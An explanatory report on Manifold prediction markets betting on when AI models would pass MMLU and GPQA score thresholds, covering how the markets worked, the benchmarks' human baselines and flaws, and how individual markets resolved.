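# Manifold markets on when AI models would pass MMLU and GPQA score thresholds, 2023–2025

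## What were traders betting on, and what does a Manifold price mean?

Manifold is a website where anyone can write a question about the future and other people bet on the answer, mostly with play money. Between 2023 and 2025, some users bet on whether and when a language model would reach a stated score on MMLU or GPQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to compare their AI models. A common interpretation is that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would reach near-top scores on such tests.

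One of these markets was *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*, created by Manifold user Gabriel Wu. An LLM is a large language model, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Wu set the bar for "human expert" at 74%, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting 39%, and allowed the model to use outside tools such as Google. Traders had to judge how likely it was that some model would beat GPT-4's score by 35 points before the deadline. It is hard to imagine making that judgment now that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which uses the part of GPQA that developers usually report. The research group Epoch AI, in *RIP classic benchmarks*, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

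### From a bet to a price

According to Manifold's *FAQ*, each new user starts with Ṁ1,000 of mana, a currency that users can't convert to cash. Traders spend mana on YES or NO shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if its side is right and nothing otherwise, so at a price of 75% a YES share costs about Ṁ0.75. Someone who thinks the chance is 85% expects to gain about Ṁ0.10 a share and has a reason to buy. Buying YES pushes the price up, and buying NO pushes it down. The price settles when no one following the market disagrees with it enough to spend more mana, which is why people read it as the traders' collective estimate of the probability of YES.

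How far one bet moves the price depends on liquidity, the amount of mana available to trade against. Manifold first matches a bet with limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated price. Any remainder goes to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades from a pool funded by the creator's fee. A common design keeps the product of the YES and NO shares in the pool constant. Under that rule, a Ṁ50 bet on YES in a market at 50% lifts the price to 69% if the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, but only to 52% if it holds 1,000 of each. In a thin market, one with few traders and little mana, the "joint probability" may reflect only the opinion of whoever bet last.

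Bets of that size are not unusual. In Wu's market, one trader bought Ṁ750 of NO. Large orders can also move prices sharply in busy markets. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee describes such spikes in the markets on GPT-4's launch date and recalls meeting people who claimed to be trading on inside information. One of them lost heavily, allegedly because the launch was delayed.

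The person who creates a question on Manifold normally settles it. The creator may use personal judgement and may settle at a percentage between YES and NO. Moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances, and only they or Manifold's staff can now cancel a market and return everyone's mana. In Manifold's launch post, the founders acknowledged that a creator could settle dishonestly or that traders could disagree with the result.

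A price therefore reflects traders' views on whether the event in the title will happen, whether anyone will run the right test, and how the creator will interpret the result. Wu took the 74% from GPQA's largest question set, while AI developers mostly publish scores on its smallest. One trader in Wu's market was about 95% sure that a leading model with web search could beat the experts on the largest set, but less than 25% sure that anyone would check. That trader could sensibly have priced the market almost anywhere between those two numbers, depending on what Wu would accept as proof.

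### How far to trust one price

Manifold defends its prices by citing their calibration. A site is well calibrated if the events it prices at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other prices. On the page for *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark in 2025?*, a market on a hard mathematics test, Manifold told visitors that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. An undated copy of the page shows 25 traders and a price of 25%. One outcome isn't enough to check whether that 25% was within 4 points of the true probability. Calibration is measured across many markets, where a price that is 20 points too high can cancel one that is 20 points too low.

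Manifold's *Calibration* also reports that accuracy stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, so a market with ten traders would be barely adequate. But Manifold says it has not yet analysed the effect of liquidity, which determines how easily one person can move a price.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an outside analysis by Expertium, compares the outcomes of Manifold's settled yes-or-no markets with their prices three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before settlement. Early prices were about 8 points too high on YES, and the gap shrank to about 1 point near the end. Markets with very little trading did only slightly better than a forecaster who always quotes the base rate, the share of markets that settle YES (about 36% across the site). In the 316 markets that users had tagged as being about language models, early prices had 11% less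 error than the base-rate forecast, and prices just before settlement had 67% less. In markets that ran for a year, prices in the first days were essentially no more informative than the base rate, which makes it hard to infer traders' expectations from a market with a distant deadline.

These numbers are rough because Expertium excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, and nobody can know either when making an early forecast. After a commenter pointed this out, Expertium said the post would go back to draft. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* also criticises the site for leaning towards YES, which gives the finding some other support. If Manifold's traders underestimated AI progress, they priced YES too low, which is the opposite of the site's usual mistake.

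### The two tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the older exam. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%, and most models of the time did little better. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

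Even then, the score depended on how the model was tested. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the prompt included up to five sample questions with answers, but about 37.7% when it included none. A six-point difference could decide a bet on whether a model would reach a fixed threshold.

The human figures for MMLU are less reliable than they seem. Unspecialised workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. The expert level of 89.8% is an estimate, since no panel of experts sat the exam. Where Hendrycks and colleagues could find real test-takers' scores, they used the 95th-percentile score, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the other exams they made "an educated guess".

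GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, dates from 2023, and its makers did pay experts to take it. The questions are meant to be hard to answer even with a web search. David Rein, the lead author, described the process in a post for NYU. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field and three skilled people from outside it then tried to answer each one. Each question was revised once, after the first expert's attempt. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on an average question, but they got only 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), against 25% for guessing.

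*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists the three nested sets of questions as Extended (546 questions), Main (448) and Diamond (198). Extended contains every question the writers submitted. A question got into Diamond only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

On the full Extended set, the experts gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein and his co-authors found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Adding back a quarter of the missing 35 points gives roughly 74%, the number in Wu's market, though no group of experts actually scored that. Rein treats it as an estimate of how many Extended questions have an objectively correct answer, and so as a ceiling on what the set can measure. Gains above that ceiling increasingly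 come from predicting the question writers' errors.

The benchmark directory LabIndex lists the expert score on Diamond as 81.3%. Traders in Wu's market noticed that this figure is circular, because Diamond consists of questions that these same experts had mostly answered correctly. New experts would probably do worse. Two secondary sources, *USA* and Artificial Analysis, give 65% as the Diamond score, although that figure comes from Extended. Of the three expert figures, 65%, 74% and 81.3%, a model that scores 70% beats only the first.

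### What would show that traders underestimated progress

A YES resolution on one of these test markets is not by itself evidence that traders were too pessimistic, because they may have expected it. The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) gives the example of a 70% forecast, which scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. By the same formula, a price of 50% before a YES scores 0.25, and a price of 85% scores 0.0225. Traders at 85% expected the result, so their YES doesn't show that progress surprised forecasters.

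Manifold reports a site-wide Brier score of 0.174. By the same formula, a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, and one who always answered with the 36% base rate would average 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23.

A market's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the date at which its price is read. Prices move towards the answer as news arrives, so the last price before settlement makes almost any crowd look accurate. For example, *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, describes how the GPT-4 launch market jumped after a Microsoft executive in Germany announced that the release was imminent. In a Manifold market on whether Polymarket, a rival betting site, is more accurate than Manifold, the creator planned to compare prices one week before settlement. That is reasonable for comparing two sites, but to find out whether people underestimated a year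 of AI progress, one would want prices from months earlier, before anyone had announced the model that passed the threshold. Surviving copies of Manifold's pages rarely include a price history, so those earlier prices are often missing.

A Brier score also doesn't show whether traders expected too much or too little of AI, because it penalises both errors equally. Detecting a bias requires checking whether YES came up more often than the prices implied, which can't be done with a single market. If the price was 30% and the result was YES, the traders' estimate may have been too low, or this may have been one of the three in ten such events that a perfect forecaster would expect to happen.

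Markets on a single benchmark are far from independent, which limits what their combined results can show about prices. If ten independent markets were correctly priced at 30%, the chance of ten YES results would be about six in a million, and anyone who saw that result could safely conclude that the prices had been too low. But if the ten markets have neighbouring score thresholds and the same deadline, one new model could clear every threshold on the day of its release. If they all resolve together in this way, the chance of ten YES results is 30%. By a standard correction, n markets whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten markets with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent markets. The planned comparison with Polymarket required at least 150 pairs of markets and admitted only those that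 were plausibly independent, which excluded many markets on politics.

Counting only the markets that have settled so far over-represents fast progress, because a market can resolve YES on the day a model passes the threshold but usually can't resolve NO until the deadline. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes a similar problem on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and checks how many of the unsettled questions forecasters had expected to be settled by then.

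Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran a more formal test on Metaculus forecasts. Its analysts found where each true value fell in the forecasters' probability distribution, then used 95% confidence intervals to check whether forecasters were more or less optimistic about benchmarks than about computing power, economics or research output. Small samples limit even this kind of test. An earlier Metaculus series on AI produced 34 settled questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that they showed no evidence of bias but were too few to support any conclusion about a single category such as benchmarks.

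## How did the MMLU markets turn out?

In several of Manifold's MMLU markets, traders bet on who would match GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which OpenAI reported in March 2023. That was 42 points more than GPT-3 scored in 2020. The table lists the scores reported for leading models from March 2023 on. The last two rows rely on benchmark directories, sourc-dev's *Highest Benchmark* and LMMarketCap's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding Leaderboard*, which are less reliable than developers' own reports.

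| Date | Model (developer) | MMLU score | Gain on previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90.0% (83.7% by another method) | 3.6 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 86.8% | none |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 88.7% | none |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 88.6% | none |
| Late 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 92.3% | 2.3 |
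| By May 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 94% | 1.7 |

If Gemini Ultra's lower score is correct, no model in the table passed 90% until o1, most of a year later. The last gain is also uncertain, because a third directory, CodeSOTA, lists the best score of 2026 as 92.4%, level with o1. Newer models don't reliably score higher. For example, sourc-dev lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.3%, slightly below the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.7%.

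One reason for the slowdown may be that MMLU scores depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, while o1's main advance was in reasoning. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters people can download) and concluded that the overall score mostly reflects how well a model retrieves facts.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave almost every model the same prompts, with five sample questions each, and some of their results differed from the developers' by as much as 5 points. In their tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.4%, 4 points below the "GPT-4 level" threshold.

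### Would an open-weight model match GPT-4?

In Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, the user mattt set the bar at an average of 86.4%. When a trader asked what "open source" meant, mattt agreed to count any model whose weights people outside the organisation could get, even if hackers had stolen them and shared them online. mattt explained that the question was about the potential for malicious use and proliferation. The same ambiguity came up in Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT4*, which required a "verifiably open source" model. One trader there asked whether a torrent containing only the weights would count.

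Meta passed the threshold in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. Matuschak (2024), in *LLaMa*, put the gap since GPT-4 at about 16 months and noted that the 70-billion-parameter version fell just short, at 86.0%. Metaculus had asked a similar question, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), about whether the public could download a model as capable as GPT-4 by 2025. It resolved YES on 23 July.

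The comparison with GPT-4 was imperfect because the tests used different prompts. Llama scored 88.6% with a prompt that contained no sample questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a prompt that contained five sample questions. Llama's base version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, scored 85.2%. But mattt's rules didn't specify a method or require a base model, so 88.6% should have been enough for YES. The surviving copy of the page shows no opening date, price, trader count or settlement, so we can't tell from it whether traders expected this.

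A market with more specific rules resolved YES even though one of its conditions went unchecked. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, which had 22 traders, required a Meta model to beat GPT-4's average score across MMLU, the science test ARC and the sentence-completion test HellaSwag before 2025. Meta had published no HellaSwag score for Llama 3.1 405B, so the market's creator left that test out. The creator resolved the market on 3 January 2025, citing the other two scores and the model's higher rating on LMSYS, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

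The HellaSwag score was probably missing because of contamination. A model is contaminated when its training data includes test questions or close paraphrases of them, which can let it recall answers instead of working them out. In mattt's market, one trader argued that a model had "technically" passed the threshold already, "through clear data contamination". The trader linked to an LMSYS post about beating GPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter model, about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and asked whether such a model would count. There is no reply in the surviving thread. Contamination is hard to rule out for MMLU because its questions came from free websites, which developers also use for training.

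### Did Gemini beat GPT-4?

The Manifold user hyperion opened *Will Google Gemini perform better (text) than GPT-4?* before Google released Gemini. The market attracted 46 traders, according to *hyperion*, Accrue's page tracking the user's markets. In the rules, hyperion planned to compare the models on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, and to settle the market as soon as accurate evaluations were available, but settlement took more than a year.

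Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 and reported 90.04% on MMLU for its largest version, Gemini Ultra. That was above GPT-4's score and the 89.8% estimate for human experts, but Google used a more elaborate method, called chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google counted the most common one. Otherwise, it counted the model's answer from a single attempt.

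Voting of this kind can raise a score without any change to the model. If a model reaches the right answer to a question in 60% of attempts, that answer will usually win a vote among 32 attempts. With the ordinary five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4. Mai and Liang therefore said that Google's comparison was not controlled.

Their own tests suggest that Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 were nearly level. They did not test Ultra, but the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 1.8 points below the figure Google reported for it. If Ultra's score had dropped by the same amount, it would have been 81.9%, half a point below GPT-4's 82.4%.

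Gemini's December launch seems to have fallen short of traders' expectations. In the comments on Yarrow's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023), a forum post from that week, one reader pointed to a Manifold market on Gemini and GPT-4 that had fallen from about 80% to about 60%. This may not have been hyperion's market, since another commenter thought a mathematics test would decide it. Ten other traders bet on whether Google had deliberately shown a weaker model to avoid speeding up competition in AI. An undated copy of that market, Manifold's *Did Google intentionally announce Gemini Ultra in a state barely outperforming GPT-4*, shows a price of 7%.

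hyperion resolved the market YES by comparing two later models, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 and GPT-4o, using results from Google's developer blog. The note recording this is dated "2025-02-01", which probably means 2 January 2025, because the equivalent note on the Llama market, which its creator settled on 3 January, is dated "2025-03-01". One trader objected that the rule about settling as soon as possible pointed to the December 2023 launch, and that the argument over 32 samples and five examples made the result debatable.

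Accrue shows a price of 55% beside this market. If that was the last price before settlement, traders still thought YES was only slightly more likely than NO, and their forecast has a Brier score of 0.20. The YES result doesn't show that traders underestimated AI, because Google had an extra year to improve the model. An earlier market by hyperion, on whether any group would develop a competitor comparable to GPT-4 by October 2023, drew 88 traders and ended at 2%.

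### Would Meta release a better Llama of the same size?

Manifold's market *Will Meta release any same-size LLaMa that performs better at MMLU* had 38 traders and stood at 70% on 20 September 2024. It would resolve YES if, by 14 October, Meta released a base model that was within 10% of the size of an existing Llama 3.1 model and scored at least half a percentage point higher on MMLU (about 70 questions). In the creator's example, a new 70-billion-parameter model would need 84.1%, because the existing one scored 83.6%.

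Traders had been even more confident earlier. One recalled buying YES at a price of 99% and was now slowly selling. Another had a standing offer to buy up to Ṁ1,000 of NO at a market price of 75%.

The surviving copy predates the settlement, but NO looks like the correct result. Meta's next release, Llama 3.2, came out in late September with models of 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters, none within 10% of Llama 3.1's 8, 70 or 405 billion. If the creator settled on NO, the 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, and traders overestimated progress. But they would mostly have misjudged Meta's release schedule, since Meta might have been able to train a better model of the right size and chosen not to release one.

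### Could any model reach 99%?

Some traders bet on near-perfect scores. Manifold's *Will a text model achieve 100% performance on the MMLU in five years?* runs until 28 June 2028. A copy of the page from April 2025 shows a price of 28%, with three traders and only Ṁ40 in the market. The same page lists two markets from a series on when the best score would pass 99%, priced at 6% for the start of 2026 and 44% for the start of 2028. Those prices imply a 40% chance that a model would pass 99% in 2026 or 2027 if none had done so earlier.

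The best reported score was 94% in May 2026, so the 6% forecast was a good one. The 44% is harder to defend, because MMLU's answer key contains mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions are flawed. For the paper, 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking for the original source where they could. Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions, including one whose official answer recommends sending the US army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

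A model can still get the point on a flawed question. If no option is correct, a guess matches the key a quarter of the time, and if two are correct, the model has an even chance of picking the one in the key. Unclear questions are harder to assess because a model may or may not pick the answer the writer intended. The table gives estimates of how many points a model would lose on flawed questions if it could otherwise answer everything correctly.

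| Flaw | Share of questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The key gives a wrong answer | 1.42% | 1.4 |
| No option is correct | 0.62% | 0.5 |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% | 0.8 |
| The question or options are unclear | 2.91% | 0 to 2.2 |
| Total | 6.49% | 2.7 to 4.8 |

On these assumptions, the practical ceiling is between about 95% and 97%. If it is 96%, GPT-4 was 9.6 points below it, o1 was 3.7 points below and GPT-5.4 is 2 points below. Each record therefore closed a large part of the remaining gap, even as the gains became smaller.

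The wrong answers in MMLU's key are enough to make the case against 99%, even if a model matches the key on every other kind of flawed question. The main test set has 14,042 questions, so a score of 99% allows 140 misses. The key is wrong on about 200. Gema and colleagues checked only a sample, so the true number could be roughly 150 to 250, but even 150 is more than the 140 allowed. With 200 wrong keys, a model would have to give the key's wrong answer at least 60 times to reach 99%.

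A model could score 99% if it had memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, which they regard as possible evidence of memorisation. A score of 99% would be a reason to suspect contamination. It would probably still settle the 100% market's sister series as YES, unless the creator excluded contaminated models, so 44% isn't necessarily absurd as a price, but it doesn't make sense as an estimate of when a model will know 99% of the answers. Gema and colleagues had published their findings ten months before the market showed that price.

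Traders neglected the same limit in a market from August 2025, Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* (2025). It resolves YES if the best average score on MMLU and four other tests rises by less than 10% between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The creator named GPT-4.5 as the leader at the time, with about 90.2% on MMLU. A 10% improvement on that would be 99.2%. If the five-test average for 2025 was above 90.9%, a 10% improvement would require a score of more than 100%, and YES would be certain. Two traders had set the price at 59%.

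## How did the GPQA markets turn out?

Between November 2023 and December 2024, the best reported score on GPQA rose from 39% to 87.7%, while the MMLU record rose by only about 6 points. The table separates ordinary scores from those obtained by majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer over many attempts. All the scores after GPT-4's are for GPQA Diamond.

| Date | Model (developer) | Score | With majority voting |
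|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 39% | |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | | 59.5% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 87.7% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 94.4% | |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.0% | |

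Most of these figures come from the models' developers. The voting score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a trader's comment, and the March 2026 score comes from *GPQA Diamond* in the directory There's AI For That.

The jump in September 2024 came from training a model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a GPQA score of 77.3% for o1 in a single attempt, against 50.6% for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model. o1 did much better in some sciences than others, scoring 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry. On MMLU, it beat GPT-4o by less than 5 points.

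Developers' GPQA scores seem more reliable than their MMLU scores. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on the best available model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference from the published scores. But Epoch's runs have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so this check would probably miss a small exaggeration. Six of the seven scores that developers had published themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was about 1 point.

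Small differences between models also mean little on such a short test. Each Diamond question is worth half a point, so the gap between o3's 87.7% and GPT-5's 85.7% is only four questions.

### Did a model beat human experts in 2024?

Gabriel Wu's market on whether an LLM would beat human experts by 1 January 2025 stood at about 50% with five months left, according to a trader's later comment. The best score at that point was 67.2%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus had scored 59.5% by the same method three and a half months before Sonnet's result. If scores had kept rising at that rate, the record would have reached about 81% by the end of the year, well above Wu's threshold of 74%.

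Two scores were weak evidence of a trend, and traders also had to allow for the chance that nobody would run the Extended set. Wu had told them early on that the 74% threshold applied to that set, and that a third party's score on it would count if developers didn't publish one.

The price rose as soon as OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them. Traders quoted the experts' score as 69.7%, which fits the "just under 70%" in a news story excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. GPQA's own experts had scored 81.3%, almost 12 points higher, so the new result supports traders' earlier suspicion that 81.3% was too high. But OpenAI didn't say in its post how many experts took part or how long they had.

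Whether o1 had passed the market's threshold now depended on which question set and which human score counted. Most of the argument on the Manifold page was between two traders, ChaosIsALadder and Usaar33.

ChaosIsALadder wanted to use Diamond because no third party had published an Extended score, the GPQA paper didn't recommend that set, and the market's description never mentioned it. The 74% expert score also included credit for mistakes the experts recognised in hindsight, so a fair test would have to give a model the same chance. On Diamond, the only unbiased human score was OpenAI's 69.7%, which o1 had easily beaten.

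Usaar33 replied that Wu had set the rule in the comments, that traders had relied on it, and that Wu should cancel the market if nobody wanted to run Extended. Usaar33 also argued that a price of 50% in August made no sense if a model needed only 69.7%, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 67.2% on Diamond. ChaosIsALadder answered that nobody knew the 69.7% figure in August, but conceded that a model that barely passed 69.7% probably wouldn't have qualified.

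Usaar33 was right about what traders thought they were betting on. But ChaosIsALadder's argument about hindsight shows that the 74% bar was stricter than the market's title, because a model could have beaten the experts' actual 65% on Extended and still missed 74%.

On Diamond, o1 scored 77.3%, above OpenAI's human baseline but about eight questions short of 81.3%. Some traders gave o1's score as 78.3%, but that was the voting score of o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an independent set of test results, lists o1 at 73.2%.

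After o1's release, Wu moved towards resolving the market YES, saying that if nobody ran Extended, the decision would be a judgement based on Diamond scores and would probably be YES. To stay objective, Wu also sold their shares in the market and promised not to bet again. ChaosIsALadder's argument then persuaded Wu to use Diamond outright, and Wu asked whether o1 already justified a YES. The market was still open on 30 November, with 56 traders and a probability of 85%. The remaining doubt was probably more about how Wu would decide than about AI performance.

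OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December made most of this argument moot. o3 scored 87.7%, higher than all three human scores. Usaar33 had said that beating 81.3% on Diamond before the deadline would be strong evidence for YES.

A strict reader could still ask for an Extended score. At 87.7%, o3 would have got about 174 of the 198 Diamond questions right. To pass 74% on Extended, it would have needed about 231 of the other 348, or 66%. By the published figures, GPQA's experts scored about 56% on those questions, some of which have disputed answers. Nobody had shown that o3 could pass, but it probably would have, because Wu's rules let a model search the web and vote among its answers.

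The market probably resolved YES, but the surviving copies of its Manifold page don't confirm this. A copy from September 2025, nine months after the deadline, shows neither a price nor a result. If Wu resolved the market YES, the August price of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and the November price of 85% has a score of 0.02.

### What was the best score of 2024?

In Jonas Vollmer's market, traders predicted the best Diamond score any AI system would achieve in credible public results before 2025, which avoided the argument about human experts. The market was part of a series by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Its rules on Manifold specified Diamond, ruled out human help and allowed "any post-training enhancements", which would presumably include majority voting. The starting point was Claude 3 Opus's score of 59.5% in March 2024.

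After o1's release, a trader in Vollmer's market quoted a passage from OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the GPQA score was 93% "if their methodology is allowed". The passage was about AIME, a mathematics exam for high-school students. OpenAI had generated 1,000 answers to each AIME problem and used a separate scoring program to choose among them. The best GPQA score in the announcement was 78.3%. A trader in Wu's market made the same mistake but withdrew it when Usaar33 objected. The surviving comments in Vollmer's market don't include a correction.

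The mistake could have affected the settlement, because 93% was higher than any real score that year, including o3's. The correct answer was 87.7%, and the matching Metaculus question, romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), settled at that value. Vollmer's market appears to have settled too, since the page lists traders' profits, but the surviving copy doesn't show the final value or any earlier forecast. One trader made Ṁ221, and nobody else made more than Ṁ20.

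### Would OpenAI's next major model pass 70% and 74%?

Matthew Barnett created two Manifold markets with the same rules but different thresholds, *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy* and *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*. Any score above 74% is also above 70%, so the 70% market should never have the lower probability. But a copy from 5 April 2025 shows the 70% market at 66%, while a copy from 12 April shows the 74% market at 85%.

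If both prices were available at once, a trader could guarantee a profit by buying one YES share in the 70% market for Ṁ0.66 and one NO share in the 74% market for Ṁ0.15, a total of Ṁ0.81.

| Model's score | YES on 70% pays | NO on 74% pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or less | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 |
| Above 70%, up to 74% | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ2 |
| Above 74% | Ṁ1 | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 |

The trader gains at least Ṁ0.19 whatever the score, a return of 23%, as long as the purchases don't move the prices and Barnett applies the same rules to both markets. The copies are a week apart, so the price in the 70% threshold market may have risen in between. The price in the 74% threshold market was steady, and was 86% on Manifold on 18 April.

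In practice, the purchases would have moved the prices a lot. Figures on the pages suggest that the two pools held about Ṁ220 and Ṁ240. Under the constant-product rule, a trader who bought both kinds of share until the prices met at about 78% would have spent roughly Ṁ134 to secure a profit of about Ṁ14. Few people would look for such a small profit. Only Ṁ217 had been traded in the 70% market, so its price may have been out of date.

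Both prices were odd for another reason, which is that OpenAI had apparently already released the model in question. Barnett's rules defined the "next major release" as the next OpenAI model to meet at least one of three conditions:

- OpenAI's staff consistently called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.
- A credible source estimated that its training took more than 10^26 calculations.
- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers considered it GPT-4's successor, if Barnett ran a poll.

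OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and its name is enough to meet the first condition. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports a GPQA score of 71.4%, so the 70% market should have settled YES and the 74% market NO. A trader who bought the pair of shares would have collected Ṁ2.

Instead, the 74% market stayed open until after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. A trader suggested that GPT-5's performance justified a YES, and the market settled that way on 28 August, according to Manifold. Nobody in the surviving comments mentions GPT-4.5. They do discuss o1, which one trader thought had settled the 70% market. Another replied that it didn't meet the definition of a major release, and suggested that GPT-4o might if Barnett ran a poll. The choice of model determines both results:

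| Model counted | Published score | 70% market | 74% market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | NO | NO |
| o1 | 77.3% | YES | YES |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | YES | NO |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | YES | YES |

Neither of the two possible defences of the settlement is convincing. Barnett's rules depend on the model's name, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview", which may not sound like a major release. The rules also allow a score achieved by any method, but it had to appear in OpenAI's first publication of the model's results, and OpenAI published only 71.4%. An unpublished score from majority voting therefore wouldn't count, though the method might have added the few points GPT-4.5 needed, since it added 5.5 to GPT-4o's score.

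The April price of 85% has a Brier score of 0.02 against the actual settlement and 0.72 against the settlement the rules seem to require. Traders probably expected Barnett to wait for GPT-5, and if so they were right. That expectation doesn't explain the 66% price in the other market, where either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would lead to YES. The surviving copies don't show how that market ended.

### Would open-weight models keep up?

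The Manifold market *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves YES if the best open-weight model is at most 7 points behind the best model overall at the end of 2026. When the market opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 59.4% and the best open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had 51.1%, a gap of 8.3 points. Traders later reported gaps of 4.2 and then 11.1 points. The market's probability of YES was 60% in a July 2025 copy of the page and 49% on 30 October 2025.

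One trader pointed out that if GPQA saturated by 2026, the market would almost always resolve YES. Once the leading model nears the test's ceiling, its score can't rise much further, so the models behind it catch up even if they remain worse at harder work. This seems to have happened. In Vals AI's September 2026 results, the leader scored 95.5%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from two Chinese developers that usually release their models' weights, scored 92.9% and 92.4%. Unless a new model widens the gap by the end of December, YES is very likely, and the October price was too low.

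### When will a model reach 95%?

Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) opened when the best score was 88.4%, according to its creator. Traders bet on the years 2025 to 2029. A copy of the page from 7 March 2026 showed a 69% chance for 2026, with four traders. By 25 March the chance was 67%, with six traders.

Models were then very close to 95% on Diamond, which requires 189 correct answers out of 198. On 5 March, OpenAI reported 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro, equivalent to 187 correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February, got exactly 189 in Vals AI's tests. Later results are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0% for that model, close to the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page comparing GPT-5 with other models, lists a best score of 97%. Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models because scores have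 saturated.

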